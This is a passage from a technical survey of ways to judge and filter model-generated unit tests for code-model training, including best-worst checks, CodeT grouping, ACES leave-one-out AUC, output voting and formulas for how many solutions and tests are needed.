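The method, called minimax selection, begins with a full pass matrix for each problem. It prefers the program that passes the most tests and pairs it with the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass. To choose the rejected program, it picks the easiest test that at least one program fails, then the lowest-scoring program that fails it. Each program and its test become a single training text, with a line between them stating that the code should satisfy the test. The preferred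 program passes its test and the rejected one fails its test, so this part of the text is accurate even if the test is wrong.

The method can fail on the six programs, where S1, S2 and S3 tie for the most passes. If the tie-break picks S1, the hardest test S1 passes is T4, which is correct. If the tie-break picks S3, the hardest test S3 passes is T5, so the training text would present a wrong program and a wrong test as the preferred answer. Choosing the hardest test is risky because few programs pass a test with an incorrect expected output, which makes that test look hard.

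Liu and colleagues checked their pairs with tests from a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. By that standard, 51.9% of the preferred programs and 16.7% of the rejected ones were correct, compared with 45.1% and 23.1% for the paper's baseline. In 36.9% of pairs, the preferred program was correct and the rejected one wrong, against 26.2% for the baseline. These figures imply that a wrong program was preferred to a correct one in only 1.7% of pairs, against 4.2% for the baseline. They also imply that in about 46% of pairs both programs were wrong, and the preferred one had only scored better.

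The gains from training were modest. StarCoder2-15B, which solved 72.0% of HumanEval before this training, reached 74.4% with DSTC and fell to 70.1% with ordinary DPO. On MBPP, ordinary DPO did slightly better, at 76.9% against 76.4%. DSTC holds out no tests, so it doesn't check the ranking that determines the pairs.

### What a pass is worth

If a suite's results are unrelated to correctness, the solution it ranks best will still beat the one it ranks worst on the held-out tests about half the time, excluding ties. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a suite is useful. If 30% of suites are useless and the rest pass the check 90% of the time, 19% of the suites that pass are useless. A failure is more informative, since 68% of the suites that fail are useless.

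A failure also doesn't show which half of the tests is to blame. Let r be the probability that the ranking tests put the better of the two programs on top, and h the probability that the held-out tests favour the better one. If the two halves make their errors independently, then

probability of a pass = rh + (1 − r)(1 − h)

The first term covers both halves being right, and the second covers both being wrong. If each half is right 80% of the time, they agree only 68% of the time, so a fairly good suite can often fail the check. If r or h is one half, the probability of a pass is one half, whatever the other value is.

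Results across many problems are easier to interpret. Let a be the share of suites that pass, ignoring ties, and u the share that are useless or misleading. If each useless or misleading suite fails at least half the time, these suites alone produce failures on at least u/2 of the problems. The total share of failures is 1 − a, so u/2 can't be more than 1 − a, which gives

u ≤ 2(1 − a)

If 900 of 1,000 suites pass, for example, at most about 20% are useless or misleading, though chance variation in a sample of that size could push this limit to about 24%. If only half pass, the limit is 100%, so the check is uninformative. The true share may be well below the limit because good suites sometimes fail too.

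The bound holds only if the ranking is at least as good as chance. The formula gives a pass probability of 0.82 when r and h are both 0.9, and also when both are 0.1, so a suite that consistently favours the worse program passes as often as one that consistently favours the better one. The bound therefore covers suites with a reasonable ranking but bad held-out tests, and does not cover suites whose tests are all misleading in the same way.

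### Ties, crashes and missing correct programs

Ties are common when there are few tests. In the six-program example, at least two programs shared first place each time a test was held out, except when it was T2. Picking one of them arbitrarily makes the result depend on the order in which the programs appear, so it is better to average over the tied programs, as Ficek and colleagues do. Ties between the top and bottom programs on the held-out tests need separate treatment. If a single held-out test passes each program by coin toss, only the top program passes a quarter of the time, only the bottom one passes a quarter of the time, and they tie the remaining half. Counting ties as passes would raise a useless test's pass rate to 75% and make the bound invalid. Counting them as failures would keep the bound valid but loosen it, because ties among good suites would also lower the share that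 pass.

Sometimes the tests don't separate the solutions at all, so there is no best or worst. Du and colleagues discard these problems. They found that nearly all of the 25 discarded problems were too easy; one, for example, was to decide whether every number in a list is even. Putting them back made little difference to training, as Qwen3-8B reached 24.4% with them and 24.8% without them.

A tie can also hide a very damaging test. Suppose T5 expected 7 instead of 9. All six programs would fail it, so their ranking would not change, the best and worst would tie on it, and the check would never flag it. But under the all-pass rule, no correct program would be rewarded because of that one test. One strategy in *EvoSyn* heavily penalizes any test that no program passes, and gives a smaller penalty to any test that every program passes. This removes impossible tests, but also valid tests that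 are too hard for all the candidates, since both produce a column of zeros.

Programs that can't run cause a related problem. Suppose the model writes a seventh program with a syntax error. It fails every test, so when T5 is held out, it ties with S5 for last place. If the tie-break picks the broken program as the worst, the best programs and the worst one all fail T5, and the reversal that exposed T5 becomes a tie that looks harmless. Almost any test that the top program passes will place it above a program that can't run, so this ranking shows very little about the test. The broken program might also be correct except for a typo, in which case it isn't really the worst. Ficek and colleagues therefore exclude programs that fail completely for reasons other than a wrong answer. S4 should stay because it crashes on only one kind of input, and handling that input is part of the programming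 task.

The top-ranked program may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that five attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B included a correct program on only 24.5% of the problems in LeetCodeDataset, which come from a coding-practice site. On the rest, a best–worst check with those five programs would compare two wrong ones. A pass would show that the tests order those two consistently, but not that the tests would accept a correct program. A varied set of candidates makes a useful comparison more likely. To get varied candidates for a related experiment, *Aletheia* (2026) sampled 16 solutions per problem from a model of middling ability at a high temperature, which makes the output more random.

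### The programs in between

The check examines only the top and bottom of the ranking, so it can miss a test suite that accepts programs that are almost right, which are the hardest to reject. Suppose the suite for the six programs contained only T1, T3 and T6. S1 and S2 would pass all three tests, S5 would fail all three, and holding out each test in turn would reveal no reversal. Yet S3 and S4 would also pass all three, so the suite would accept half of the wrong programs. As the previous section showed, wrong programs that a suite always accepts can persist through training indefinitely.

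To measure how much a wider comparison adds, Du and colleagues used their starting strategy and compared the chosen suite's verdicts with those of the human tests on the best and worst K of 16 solutions. The verdicts matched on 58.9% of problems for K = 1, on 55.4% for K = 2, and on 53.6% for both K = 4 and K = 8, where K = 8 covers every solution. Comparing only two solutions therefore missed a disagreement on about 5% of problems. Requiring the top solution to be correct had a larger effect, lowering the share to 48.2% whether they compared two solutions or all 16.

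That result is reassuring about the shortcut, but it comes from a small set of labelled problems and a single strategy. It also depends on human tests to establish that the top solution is correct, and the unlabelled check can't establish that. Ficek and colleagues report a measure of the full ranking alongside Top-1 and Bottom-1 accuracy. Sun and colleagues' leave-one-out AUC compares each held-out test with the ranking of all the solutions.

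### When programs and tests share a mistake

The check assumes that correct programs all give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in different ways, which *UCoder* (2025) states as a principle for choosing between programs. If so, wrong programs can't keep outvoting correct ones. The assumption fails when programs share a misreading of the problem, because they all give the same wrong output.

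Suppose most of the programs make S3's mistake. S1 is now the only correct program, four others count duplicates separately as S3 does, and S6 is unchanged. The six tests are the same as before, and T5 is still the only wrong one. When T2 is held out, the four mistaken programs rank first and S6 ranks last. All four fail T2 and S6 passes it, so the check removes T2, even though it is correct. With T2 removed, five programs tie for first place. Four of them pass T5 and S6 fails it, so the check keeps T5, even though it is wrong.

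Before the check, no program passed all six tests, so the suite gave no training signal. The five tests left after the check accept all four mistaken programs and reject the correct one. The suite's J on these programs is now 0 − 4/5 = −0.8, and training on it would teach the model to count duplicates separately.

The outcome depends on which program comes last. If S5 had come last instead of S6, the check would have removed T5 and kept T2. But if the test writer had also made the mistake in T2 and expected 5, both wrong tests would pass the check, whichever of the two programs came last.

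Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which two parts fail together from the same cause. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), which is about software written by AI agents, a separate test writer reduces the risk only if it doesn't pick up the misunderstanding from the code, the earlier tests or the reasoning behind them. Ficek and colleagues' results support this. Every model they tried wrote much worse tests when shown a solution that might be wrong, even though the prompt warned against trusting it.

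Programs can also agree by accident. *ExeCRE* (2026) gives an example in which wrong programs have two different bugs. Two inputs each trigger only one kind of bug, and the majority answer is correct. A third input triggers both kinds, and four wrong programs give the same wrong answer. Such accidental agreement is more likely when there are few possible answers. Wang and colleagues observe that incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect solutions, but they list three exceptions: tests of low accuracy, ambiguous problems and problems with only two possible outputs.

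Two studies outside ordinary coding problems measured how often models all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to four models from different families. On six questions, all four models gave the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. The researchers excluded two of these after inspection, which left a rate of about 2%. Each of the other four errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. On 530 mathematics problems, the models were never unanimously wrong. So using several model families reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

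*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes a case closer to test generation. A model wrote families of logic puzzles, each with a program to check answers and two more checkers derived independently. Human reviewers examined 100 families and found 15 unusable. In five of these, the checkers used different logic, which comparing them could reveal. In three others, all the checkers used the same flawed algorithm, which worked on simple cases but failed on harder ones.

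## Scoring each test by its agreement with the others

The best–worst check uses only two programs from each ranking. If a model has written 16 programs for a problem, the other 14 have also run on every test, so their results can be used without any more runs. Several methods use the whole pass matrix. Most of them began as ways to pick the best program from a large batch, so their published results don't always hold when the tests are used as rewards.

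### Grouping solutions by the tests they pass

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the same model write up to 1,000 programs for a problem and, from a different prompt, a large set of tests. Their method puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and gives each group a score:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

It then picks any program from the top group. A program with an unusual bug may pass as many tests as a correct one, but few other programs will pass the same set.

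In the six-program example, S1, S2 and S3 each pass five tests, so counting passes leaves them tied. S1 and S2 pass the same five, so their group scores 2 × 5 = 10. S3 is alone in its group and scores 5, so the correct programs, S1 and S2, rank above it.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a randomly chosen program was correct for 47.0% of HumanEval problems, while CodeT chose a correct program for 65.8%. Grouping programs by their raw outputs, without using the tests' expected outputs, reached 55.1%, so the model-written expected outputs added about ten points. On CodeContests, a much harder set, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, although 13.9% of the problems had at least one correct program among the 1,000 generated.

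Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. When four of the six programs share a misreading, as in the previous section, their group scores 4 × 5 = 20 and the one correct program scores 5.

### Leave-one-out AUC

CodeT ranks programs but does not score individual tests. Sun and colleagues' method, ACES, scores each test. It holds out the test, ranks all the programs by how many of the other tests they pass, and computes the chance that a program passing the held-out test ranks above one failing it, counting a tie as half.

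This probability is the leave-one-out AUC. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. A value of 1 means the held-out test fully agrees with the others, 0.5 means it is unrelated to them, and a value below 0.5 means it tends to contradict them.

S3 and S5 pass T5 and the other four programs fail it, which makes eight pairs of one passing and one failing program. On the remaining five tests, S1 and S2 each pass five, S3 and S4 each pass four, S6 passes three and S5 passes none. S3 therefore passes more of these tests than S6, the same number as S4, and fewer than S1 and S2, while S5 passes fewer than all four. With a tie counted as half, T5 scores 1.5/8, or 0.19.

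| Test | Leave-one-out AUC | After removing T5 | Discriminative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| T2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.94 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| T4 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| T5 | 0.19 | – | −0.50 |
| T6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

T5 stands out clearly. T2 looks useless, as it did in the best–worst check, until removing T5 raises T2's score to 0.625. The score doesn't directly measure usefulness, though. T1 and T6 get perfect scores even though they are the weakest correct tests and catch only S5.

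### From agreement to discriminative power

Sun and colleagues prove how the score relates to discriminative power, which nobody can compute without knowing which programs are correct:

expected score − ½ = [π(1 − π) / p(1 − p)] × (A − ½) × δ

Here δ is the test's discriminative power, π is the share of programs that are correct, and p is the share that pass the test. A is the probability that the other tests rank a random correct program above a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

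This follows from comparing a randomly drawn program that passes the test with one that fails it. If the first is correct and the second is wrong, the other tests rank the first higher with probability A. If the first is wrong and the second is correct, they do so with probability 1 − A. If both are correct or both are wrong, there is no reason for either to rank higher, so the probability is ½. The expected score therefore differs from ½ by (A − ½) times the difference between the probabilities of the first two cases. By Bayes' rule, that difference is π(1 − π)δ / [p(1 − p)].

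When A is above ½, tests that favour correct programs score above ½ on average and misleading tests score below it. When A is below ½, this reverses. You can't tell from the pass matrix which case applies, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" reverses the signs of both δ and A − ½, which leaves the score unchanged. If all the candidates are wrong, there is no difference between correct and wrong programs to measure.

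ACES therefore has to assume that the tests are useful on average. The mean discriminative power of the m tests must exceed 2√(ln 2 / m), which guarantees that A is above ½ whichever test is held out. If the mean meets this condition, the guarantee holds however misleading any individual test is. The threshold is about 0.07 for 500 tests but 0.68 for six. The six tests in the example average only 0.29, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, although A is still above ½ for each one.

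Sun and colleagues used the true labels to check how often the assumption holds on problems with both correct and wrong programs. It held for 83.1% of these problems on HumanEval, 82.1% on HumanEval+, which has stricter tests, and 71.1% on MBPP. On 52 of the 239 MBPP problems, the average was zero or negative, so on balance the tests didn't favour the correct programs.

### Turning scores into weights

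The simpler version of the method, ACES-C, gives each test a weight and ranks programs by the total weight of the tests they pass:

weight = max(0, score − ½) × p(1 − p)

The first factor drops every test that scores ½ or less. The second cancels the p(1 − p) term in the identity, because that term exaggerates the scores of tests that almost every program passes or almost every program fails. If the assumption holds, a test's expected score after this correction is nearly proportional to its discriminative power.

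In the example, T3 gets a weight of 0.097, T4 gets 0.083, T1 and T6 get 0.069 each, and T2 and T5 get zero. T1 and T6, which previously had the highest scores, now have the lowest non-zero weights. But only T2 catches S3's bug, and its weight is zero, so S3 still ties with the two correct programs. Recalculating without T5 gives T2 a weight of 0.028, which is enough to break the tie.

ACES-O automates this kind of recalculation. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them in small steps to increase the weighted sum of the scores, recomputing the scores with the new weights after each step. Sun and colleagues constructed a hard case with eight programs, six useful tests and four strongly misleading ones. ACES-C gave weight to only two of the useful tests and ranked a wrong program third. ACES-O ranked the three correct programs highest, and all six useful tests ended with scores above ½.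 This process could entrench a bad ranking, because tests gain weight by agreeing with the programs currently ranked highest.

### Gains in choosing solutions

The main experiments used about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows the percentage of each method's top choices that were correct.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
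| Random program | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| Majority voting (most tests passed) | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| ACES-C | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
| ACES-O | 84.15 | 74.39 | 72.37 |

ACES-O beat majority voting by 6 problems out of 164 on HumanEval, 8 on HumanEval+ and 16 out of 427 on MBPP. Some of that lead may depend on its settings, which differed between benchmarks and could shift the results by up to two points. ACES-C, which has no settings to tune, beat majority voting by 4, 3 and 11 problems on the same benchmarks, but did slightly worse than CodeT on MBPP.

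The largest gains on MBPP came from problems with a mix of useful and misleading tests. ACES-O solved 52 of these 89 problems, ACES-C solved 46 and majority voting solved 35. No method solved more than one of the 14 problems with the worst tests. A method that also uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, reached 75.88% on MBPP, so the pass matrix leaves out some useful evidence.

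On harder problems, majority voting can be worse than choosing at random. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on LeetCodeDataset with three other models, each of which wrote its own programs and tests. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, a random program was correct 20.68% of the time, the majority choice 17.11% and ACES-C's choice 25.00%. ACES-C also did best with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B. With the 14B model, ACES-O scored lower than majority voting, at 21.49% against 23.25%.

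None of these experiments trained a model on the selected tests. Choosing a solution only requires ranking one correct program first, but a reward has to be accurate for every program the model writes.

### Why a useful vote can be a bad reward

Suppose a problem allows tied items in any order, but a test accepts only one order. If 70% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass it, the test has a discriminative power of 0.5, as high as T2's. With five such tests, a correct program passes 3.5 on average and a wrong one passes 1, so counting passes separates them well. But under the all-pass rule, only 17% of correct programs would get a reward if the tests' results were independent. Sun and colleagues keep such partly wrong tests on purpose, because a filter that removes every incorrect test loses ranking information. Keeping them is sensible for choosing a solution but would badly damage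 an all-pass reward.

When each input has only one correct output, either every correct program passes a test or none does, unless time limits interfere. A test with an incorrect expected output therefore has a discriminative power of zero or less, though often only slightly less. If no correct program passes a test and 2% of wrong ones do, its discriminative power is −0.02. Such a test has little effect on a vote among 500 tests, but under the all-pass rule it prevents every correct program from being rewarded.

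Sun and colleagues also tried using the scores only as a filter, dropping tests at or below ½ and counting the rest equally. The filter improved on majority voting by 0.61 points on HumanEval and 0.70 on MBPP but made no difference on HumanEval+, so most of ACES-C's gain came from the weights. They explain that most misleading tests have a discriminative power near zero, so removing them barely changes a vote. But those tests can ruin an all-pass reward, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would help little in training.

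The ACES results suggest that keeping only tests that score above ½ would let through many misleading ones. At least 94.8% of the useful tests scored above ½, but the paper's figures imply that about half of the misleading tests on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP did too. ACES also sets aside tests that every program fails, since they don't affect the ranking, so someone preparing an all-pass reward would have to examine those tests separately.

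For such a reward, it is more useful to know whether the best-ranked programs pass a test than whether the test agrees with the whole ranking.

### Keeping the tests that the best solution passes

Taherkhani and colleagues use this criterion in a method called ConVerTest. A model first writes the outline of a test, with an input and a function call but no expected result. It then completes the outline several times, and the method keeps the most common completion (self-consistency). The model also writes several programs, revising each one after answering questions about its possible faults.

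The method groups the programs as CodeT does, but multiplies the number of tests passed by the square root of the group's size, so that group size counts for less. It then takes a program from the highest-scoring group and keeps only the tests that program passes. In the six-program example, it would choose S1 or S2 and discard only T5.

The next table shows the percentage of tests that were valid, meaning a reference solution passed them. The last column gives the share of valid tests that the filter kept.

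| Benchmark and model | Written in one step | After self-consistency | After the filter | Valid tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigCodeBench-Hard* | | | | |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 72 | 86 | 95 |
| Gemma 12B | 35 | 51 | 90 | 90 |
| *LBPP* | | | | |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54 | 73 | 88 | 93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70 | 77 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemma 12B | 38 | 53 | 84 | 89 |

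After filtering, the three models' tests were similar in quality, even though their original tests varied widely. The share of code lines the tests exercised and the share of deliberately planted bugs they caught each fell by at most two percentage points. The filter also discarded fewer valid tests when the programs were better. When Qwen3-Coder skipped the revision step on BigCodeBench-Hard, the filter kept 85% of valid tests, down from 91%.

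The remaining 9–16% of invalid tests are probably concentrated in a minority of problems. If the chosen program is correct and each input has one right answer, every test it passes is valid. Invalid tests should therefore remain mainly where the chosen program is wrong, and on those problems the filter also removes the tests that would have exposed the error. A filtered suite is likely to contain either no invalid tests or several.

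### Voting on outputs

The programs' outputs contain more information than the pass matrix. For T5's input, [9, 9, 8], four of the six programs return 8 and two return 9, so a majority vote on the output would correct the test instead of discarding it.

Wu and colleagues generate only the test inputs for their synthetic contest problems and set each expected output by a vote among the solutions' outputs. They then split the tests randomly in half and score each solution by the tests it passes in one half, with weights from 1 for the smallest quarter of the input files to 4 for the largest. They check whether the top-scoring solution also ranks first on the held-out half, where all tests count equally. The strict version discards the problem if it doesn't.

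This is close to a best–worst check, except that it compares the top solution with all the others. It is better at catching lucky winners than wrong outputs, because the same solutions voted on both halves. If most of them share a bug, a solution with that bug can win on both halves.

On 500 TACO problems with known answers, the vote was 94.4% accurate with four solutions, 94.7% with eight, and 95.1% with sixteen. Quadrupling the number of solutions should have helped much more if they made independent mistakes, so many of the remaining errors probably come from mistakes the solutions share. With eight solutions, the selected one passed all 20 known tests on 85.0% of the problems.

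The 87.3% accuracy in the human audit is measured per problem, whereas the TACO figures are measured per test. Of the incorrect outputs, 94% were empty because the problem asked for a function and didn't specify any printed output. Agreement would do little to catch these, since programs that print nothing all agree. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule that rejects empty outputs.

The selected solutions were also correct for 87.3% of the audited problems, so the solution and the outputs were both correct for at least 74.6%. But in a separate measurement on synthetic problems, the selected solution passed every voted test only 23.7% of the time. If many such suites remained in training, an all-pass reward would reject even the best available solution on most of them, unlike Wu and colleagues' fractional reward.

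### What the agreement estimates

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) shows that several of these methods estimate the same quantity, which is the probability that a program is correct according to the model's own beliefs. One estimate counts how many of the model's other programs behave the same way. Another, used in majority voting, counts how many of the model's tests the program passes. CodeT multiplies the two counts.

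Menet and colleagues had three models write ten programs and ten test suites per problem, and counting the tests each program passed consistently worked better than counting the programs similar to it. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of quantum-programming problems, a random program was correct 41.96% of the time, the program most like the others 47.69%, and the one that passed the largest share of tests 54.13%. The two counts would give the same answer on average if a model's programs and tests reflected exactly the same beliefs.

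Menet and colleagues also point out that CodeT counts two programs as completely different if they differ on a single test, so chance differences can split a large group. They prove that measuring partial similarity instead gives a less noisy estimate, with a signal-to-noise ratio at least m² times as high for m test suites. On the quantum problems, replacing exact groups with partial similarity raised CodeT's accuracy from 51.33% to 54.13%.

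Sampling more programs and tests reduces the noise further, but it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model usually interprets the problem. If most of the samples are based on a misreading, a larger sample will make that misreading look more certain.

A related experiment suggests how large this remaining error can be. Qwen3-235B revised its programs over ten rounds, using feedback from either the true tests or its own. Its final accuracy was higher with the true tests than with its own by 30.68 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 16.08 points on the quantum problems, but about the same on LeetCodeDataset. Menet and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous problem descriptions, and LeetCode problems usually include worked examples. When they added examples and a description of the true tests to the quantum problems, the improvement over the first round rose from 3.21 to 7.13 points.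 Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 made almost no progress with their own tests on the same problems, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of those tests.

### When one model writes both programs and tests

The identity behind ACES assumes that among correct programs, and likewise among wrong ones, passing one test is independent of passing another. Real wrong programs break this assumption because some have one small bug and others fail almost every test.

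For example, only S5 fails T1, and three of the five programs that pass T1 are also wrong. All three rank above S5, which fails nearly every test, so T1 scores 1.00. Under the assumption, each of the three would rank above S5 only half the time, and the identity would predict a score of 0.65. T1 scores high because it separates slightly wrong programs from a very wrong one, which doesn't help to find the correct ones. This can happen even if different models write the programs and the tests.

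Shared mistakes are more serious. In the shared-misreading case, T2 is correct but scores 0, and T5 is wrong but scores 0.5. Dropping T2 raises T5's score to 0.75. Using the whole ranking therefore leads to the same error as comparing only the best and worst programs. The four tests that distinguish between any of the programs still have a positive average discriminative power, but it is only 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.83 for four tests.

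The measured gains in choosing solutions already include the effect of shared mistakes, because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote both the programs and the tests in the main ACES experiments, as did each model in the CodeT experiments. The theoretical guarantee, however, depends on the tests being independent, and Sun and colleagues leave correlations between tests to future work. On a particular problem, a score above ½ doesn't prove that a test favours correct programs.

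Mixing solutions from different models helps a little. Wu and colleagues compared several mixes on the same problems and inputs. A vote among four DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the right output 89.91% of the time, compared with 92.55% for two solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B. Using four from each raised this only to 92.94%. The gain from mixing is smaller than the difference between experiments, since four DeepSeek-R1 solutions had reached 94.4% in the earlier measurement on TACO.

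Adding a second model can correct for mistakes that only the first one makes, but both may interpret an unclear description the same way. Taherkhani and colleagues had people sort 100 invalid tests by cause. In 19%, the test called the wrong function or used it incorrectly, and most programs would expose this error by failing the test. Another 27% got the required logic or an edge case wrong, and 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. A model writing programs could easily make the mistakes in these last two groups too, especially when the description is at fault.

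Examples in the problem statement provide evidence from outside the model. *BACE* (2026), a method that improves programs and tests together, lowers its confidence in a group of agreeing programs and tests if the group fails these public examples, however large the group is. In the shared-misreading case, the example [5, 5, 4] → 4 would expose the mistake, because all four mistaken programs fail it. However, a program can pass every example and still be wrong on other inputs, and when a model has written the problem, the examples may be wrong too.

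## How many solutions, tests and executions are needed

A larger pass matrix gives more evidence about the tests, but every extra solution has to run on every test. The right size depends mainly on how often the model solves the problem and how well the tests separate correct programs from wrong ones. A few formulas use these two quantities to give a rough size, but they assume that solutions and tests are independent samples, so they work best as starting points.

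### A correct solution and a wrong one

Comparing solutions says little about a suite unless at least one of them is correct and at least one is wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then all n of its solutions are correct with probability p<sup>n</sup> and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The sample therefore contains both kinds with probability

1 − p<sup>n</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

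If the model solves a problem with probability p, a 95% chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong solution takes 6 solutions when p is 0.5, 29 when it is 0.1 and 149 when it is 0.02. For small p, the number is close to 3/p. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time also takes 29 solutions, because wrong ones are then as scarce as correct ones are when p is 0.1.

A fixed sample size therefore suits some problems much better than others. Sixteen solutions, the number Du and colleagues sampled, almost always include both correct and incorrect solutions when p is 0.5, but do so 81% of the time when p is 0.1 and 28% of the time when it is 0.02. Sampling in small batches until both kinds appear takes less compute, because the average number of solutions needed is 3, 10 and 50 for the same three values of p. Without labels, it is hard to know when to stop, because different test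 results show that two programs behave differently but not that either is correct.

For some problems, no practical sample is large enough to include a correct solution. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) studied whether small models can match larger ones by making several attempts. For 57% of its LiveCodeBench problems, none of the 500 attempts was correct.

Some of these failures may have little to do with programming ability. In a separate experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 26.5% of LiveCodeBench answers put the code in the format the evaluation software expected, and the others never passed. After 50 attempts, 93 of the 175 problems had no usable answer, whereas fewer than one in a million would have had none if formatting failures were independent. Reading a few failed answers would reveal such a fault sooner than sampling more answers.

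A small model is often good enough to supply the sample of solutions, provided it can solve the problem. On BigCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trailed a 32-billion-parameter one by 8.7 percentage points on the first attempt, but by only 1.4 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts. On LiveCodeBench, the gap at 50 attempts was 5.7 points. Parallel sampling also takes less time than the number of solutions suggests. Galanti and colleagues found that eight attempts by the smaller model on MBPP+ took only 1.73 times as long as one.

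### Copies, crashes and variety

A sampled program that duplicates an earlier one produces an identical row in the pass matrix, so running it adds no information. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) format all programs the same way and merge exact matches before running them. They break ties by the number of copies, since a program that the model writes often is more likely to be right.

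The best–worst check also has to leave out programs that can't run, which can greatly increase the sample needed. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, 40% crash immediately, and 10% run but give some wrong answers. The sample has to include at least one of that last 10%, which takes 29 solutions instead of 6.

A wrong program that runs can still be too easy to reject. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for test-writing methods from programs people had submitted to contests. They removed wrong programs that failed more than 80% of the existing tests, because even a mediocre suite would reject them. Such programs are fine as the bottom solution in a best–worst check, but they don't show whether a suite can catch subtle bugs.

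A higher sampling temperature, a mix of models, or a weaker model can supply varied mistakes. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a weaker model to write wrong solutions, then discarded tests that failed to reject them. The mistakes should still resemble those of the model in training, because the suite will score that model's programs.

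### Tests for one pair of solutions

A correct solution and a wrong one can be compared by counting how many tests each passes. A test adds 1 to the correct solution's lead if only the correct one passes, subtracts 1 if only the wrong one passes, and otherwise changes nothing. On average it adds d, its discriminative power for this pair. Sun and colleagues note that exam designers use a similar measure to see whether a question separates strong students from weak ones.

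If the m tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the total can stray from its average of md:

probability that the wrong solution ties or leads ≤ exp(−md²/2)

Keeping this probability below 5% takes 24 tests when d is 0.5, 67 when it is 0.3 and 150 when it is 0.2. Halving d quadruples the number of tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* proves a similar result for picking the solution that passes the most tests. The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of tests, provided the tests expose wrong solutions more often than they mislabel the correct one. If d is negative, adding tests makes the wrong order more likely.

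The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case. Suppose each test independently passes the correct solution 90% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. Then d is 0.5, and the bound requires 24 tests to keep the error below 5%, although an exact calculation shows that six are enough.

However, d can be much smaller for a nearly correct program than for a typical wrong one. If a correct solution passes 98% of tests and a nearly correct one passes 88%, d is 0.1 and the bound rises to 600 tests. The best–worst check needs fewer tests than a full ranking partly because the two solutions it compares usually differ a lot.

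### Tests for a whole group of solutions

Ranking a correct solution above every wrong one is harder than ranking it above just one, because any of the wrong ones could pass the tests by chance. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked out how many tests this takes. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write tests in small batches. A solution gets one vote for each batch it passes completely.

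Their formula adds the chance of a wrong order over all the wrong solutions. For N solutions, of which a share q is correct, and a target probability q′ of choosing a correct one, the number of batches is

M = 2 ln[(1 − q)N / (1 − q′)] / Δ², where Δ = v(1 + c) − 1

v is the probability that a test is valid, and c is the branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. The formula treats each batch as a single test. A correct program passes with probability v. A wrong program passes unless the test is valid and reaches the faulty path, so it passes with probability 1 − vc. Δ is the difference between these two probabilities and corresponds to d.

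Shi and colleagues estimated M for 100 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini:

| Share of tests that are valid | Batches for HumanEval+ | Batches for MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71 | 67 |
| 80% | 30 | 29 |
| 85% | 21 | 20 |

About 85% of the trained model's tests were valid, so the formula gives a requirement of roughly 20 batches. But in the experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 10 batches and improved little up to 100. Batches averaged 2.4 checks on HumanEval+ and 3.1 on MBPP+, so ten batches amount to 24–31 individual tests. *CodeChemist* (2025) reached a similar number with a different method. It generated ten solutions per problem and reports that 8–10 tests were enough to filter them, while fewer than five separated them poorly.

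The number of solutions matters much less than test quality because it enters the formula through a logarithm. At 85% validity, going from 100 to 200 solutions adds only about three batches. On LeetCode problems, the trained model's tests covered 91.6% of branches and were valid 75.5% of the time. That validity rate would raise the requirement to about 49 batches if nothing else changed.

The formula assumes that a valid test reveals a bug whenever it reaches the faulty path, which is optimistic because many bugs affect only a few of the inputs that reach that path. It also assumes, too pessimistically, that wrong programs pass every invalid test, when in practice they fail most of them. Because of this second assumption, the formula gives no answer when fewer than about half of the tests are valid, as with the Codeforces tests that Wang and colleagues measured. A vote on such tests could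 still favour correct programs.

### Scaling up to 100 tests

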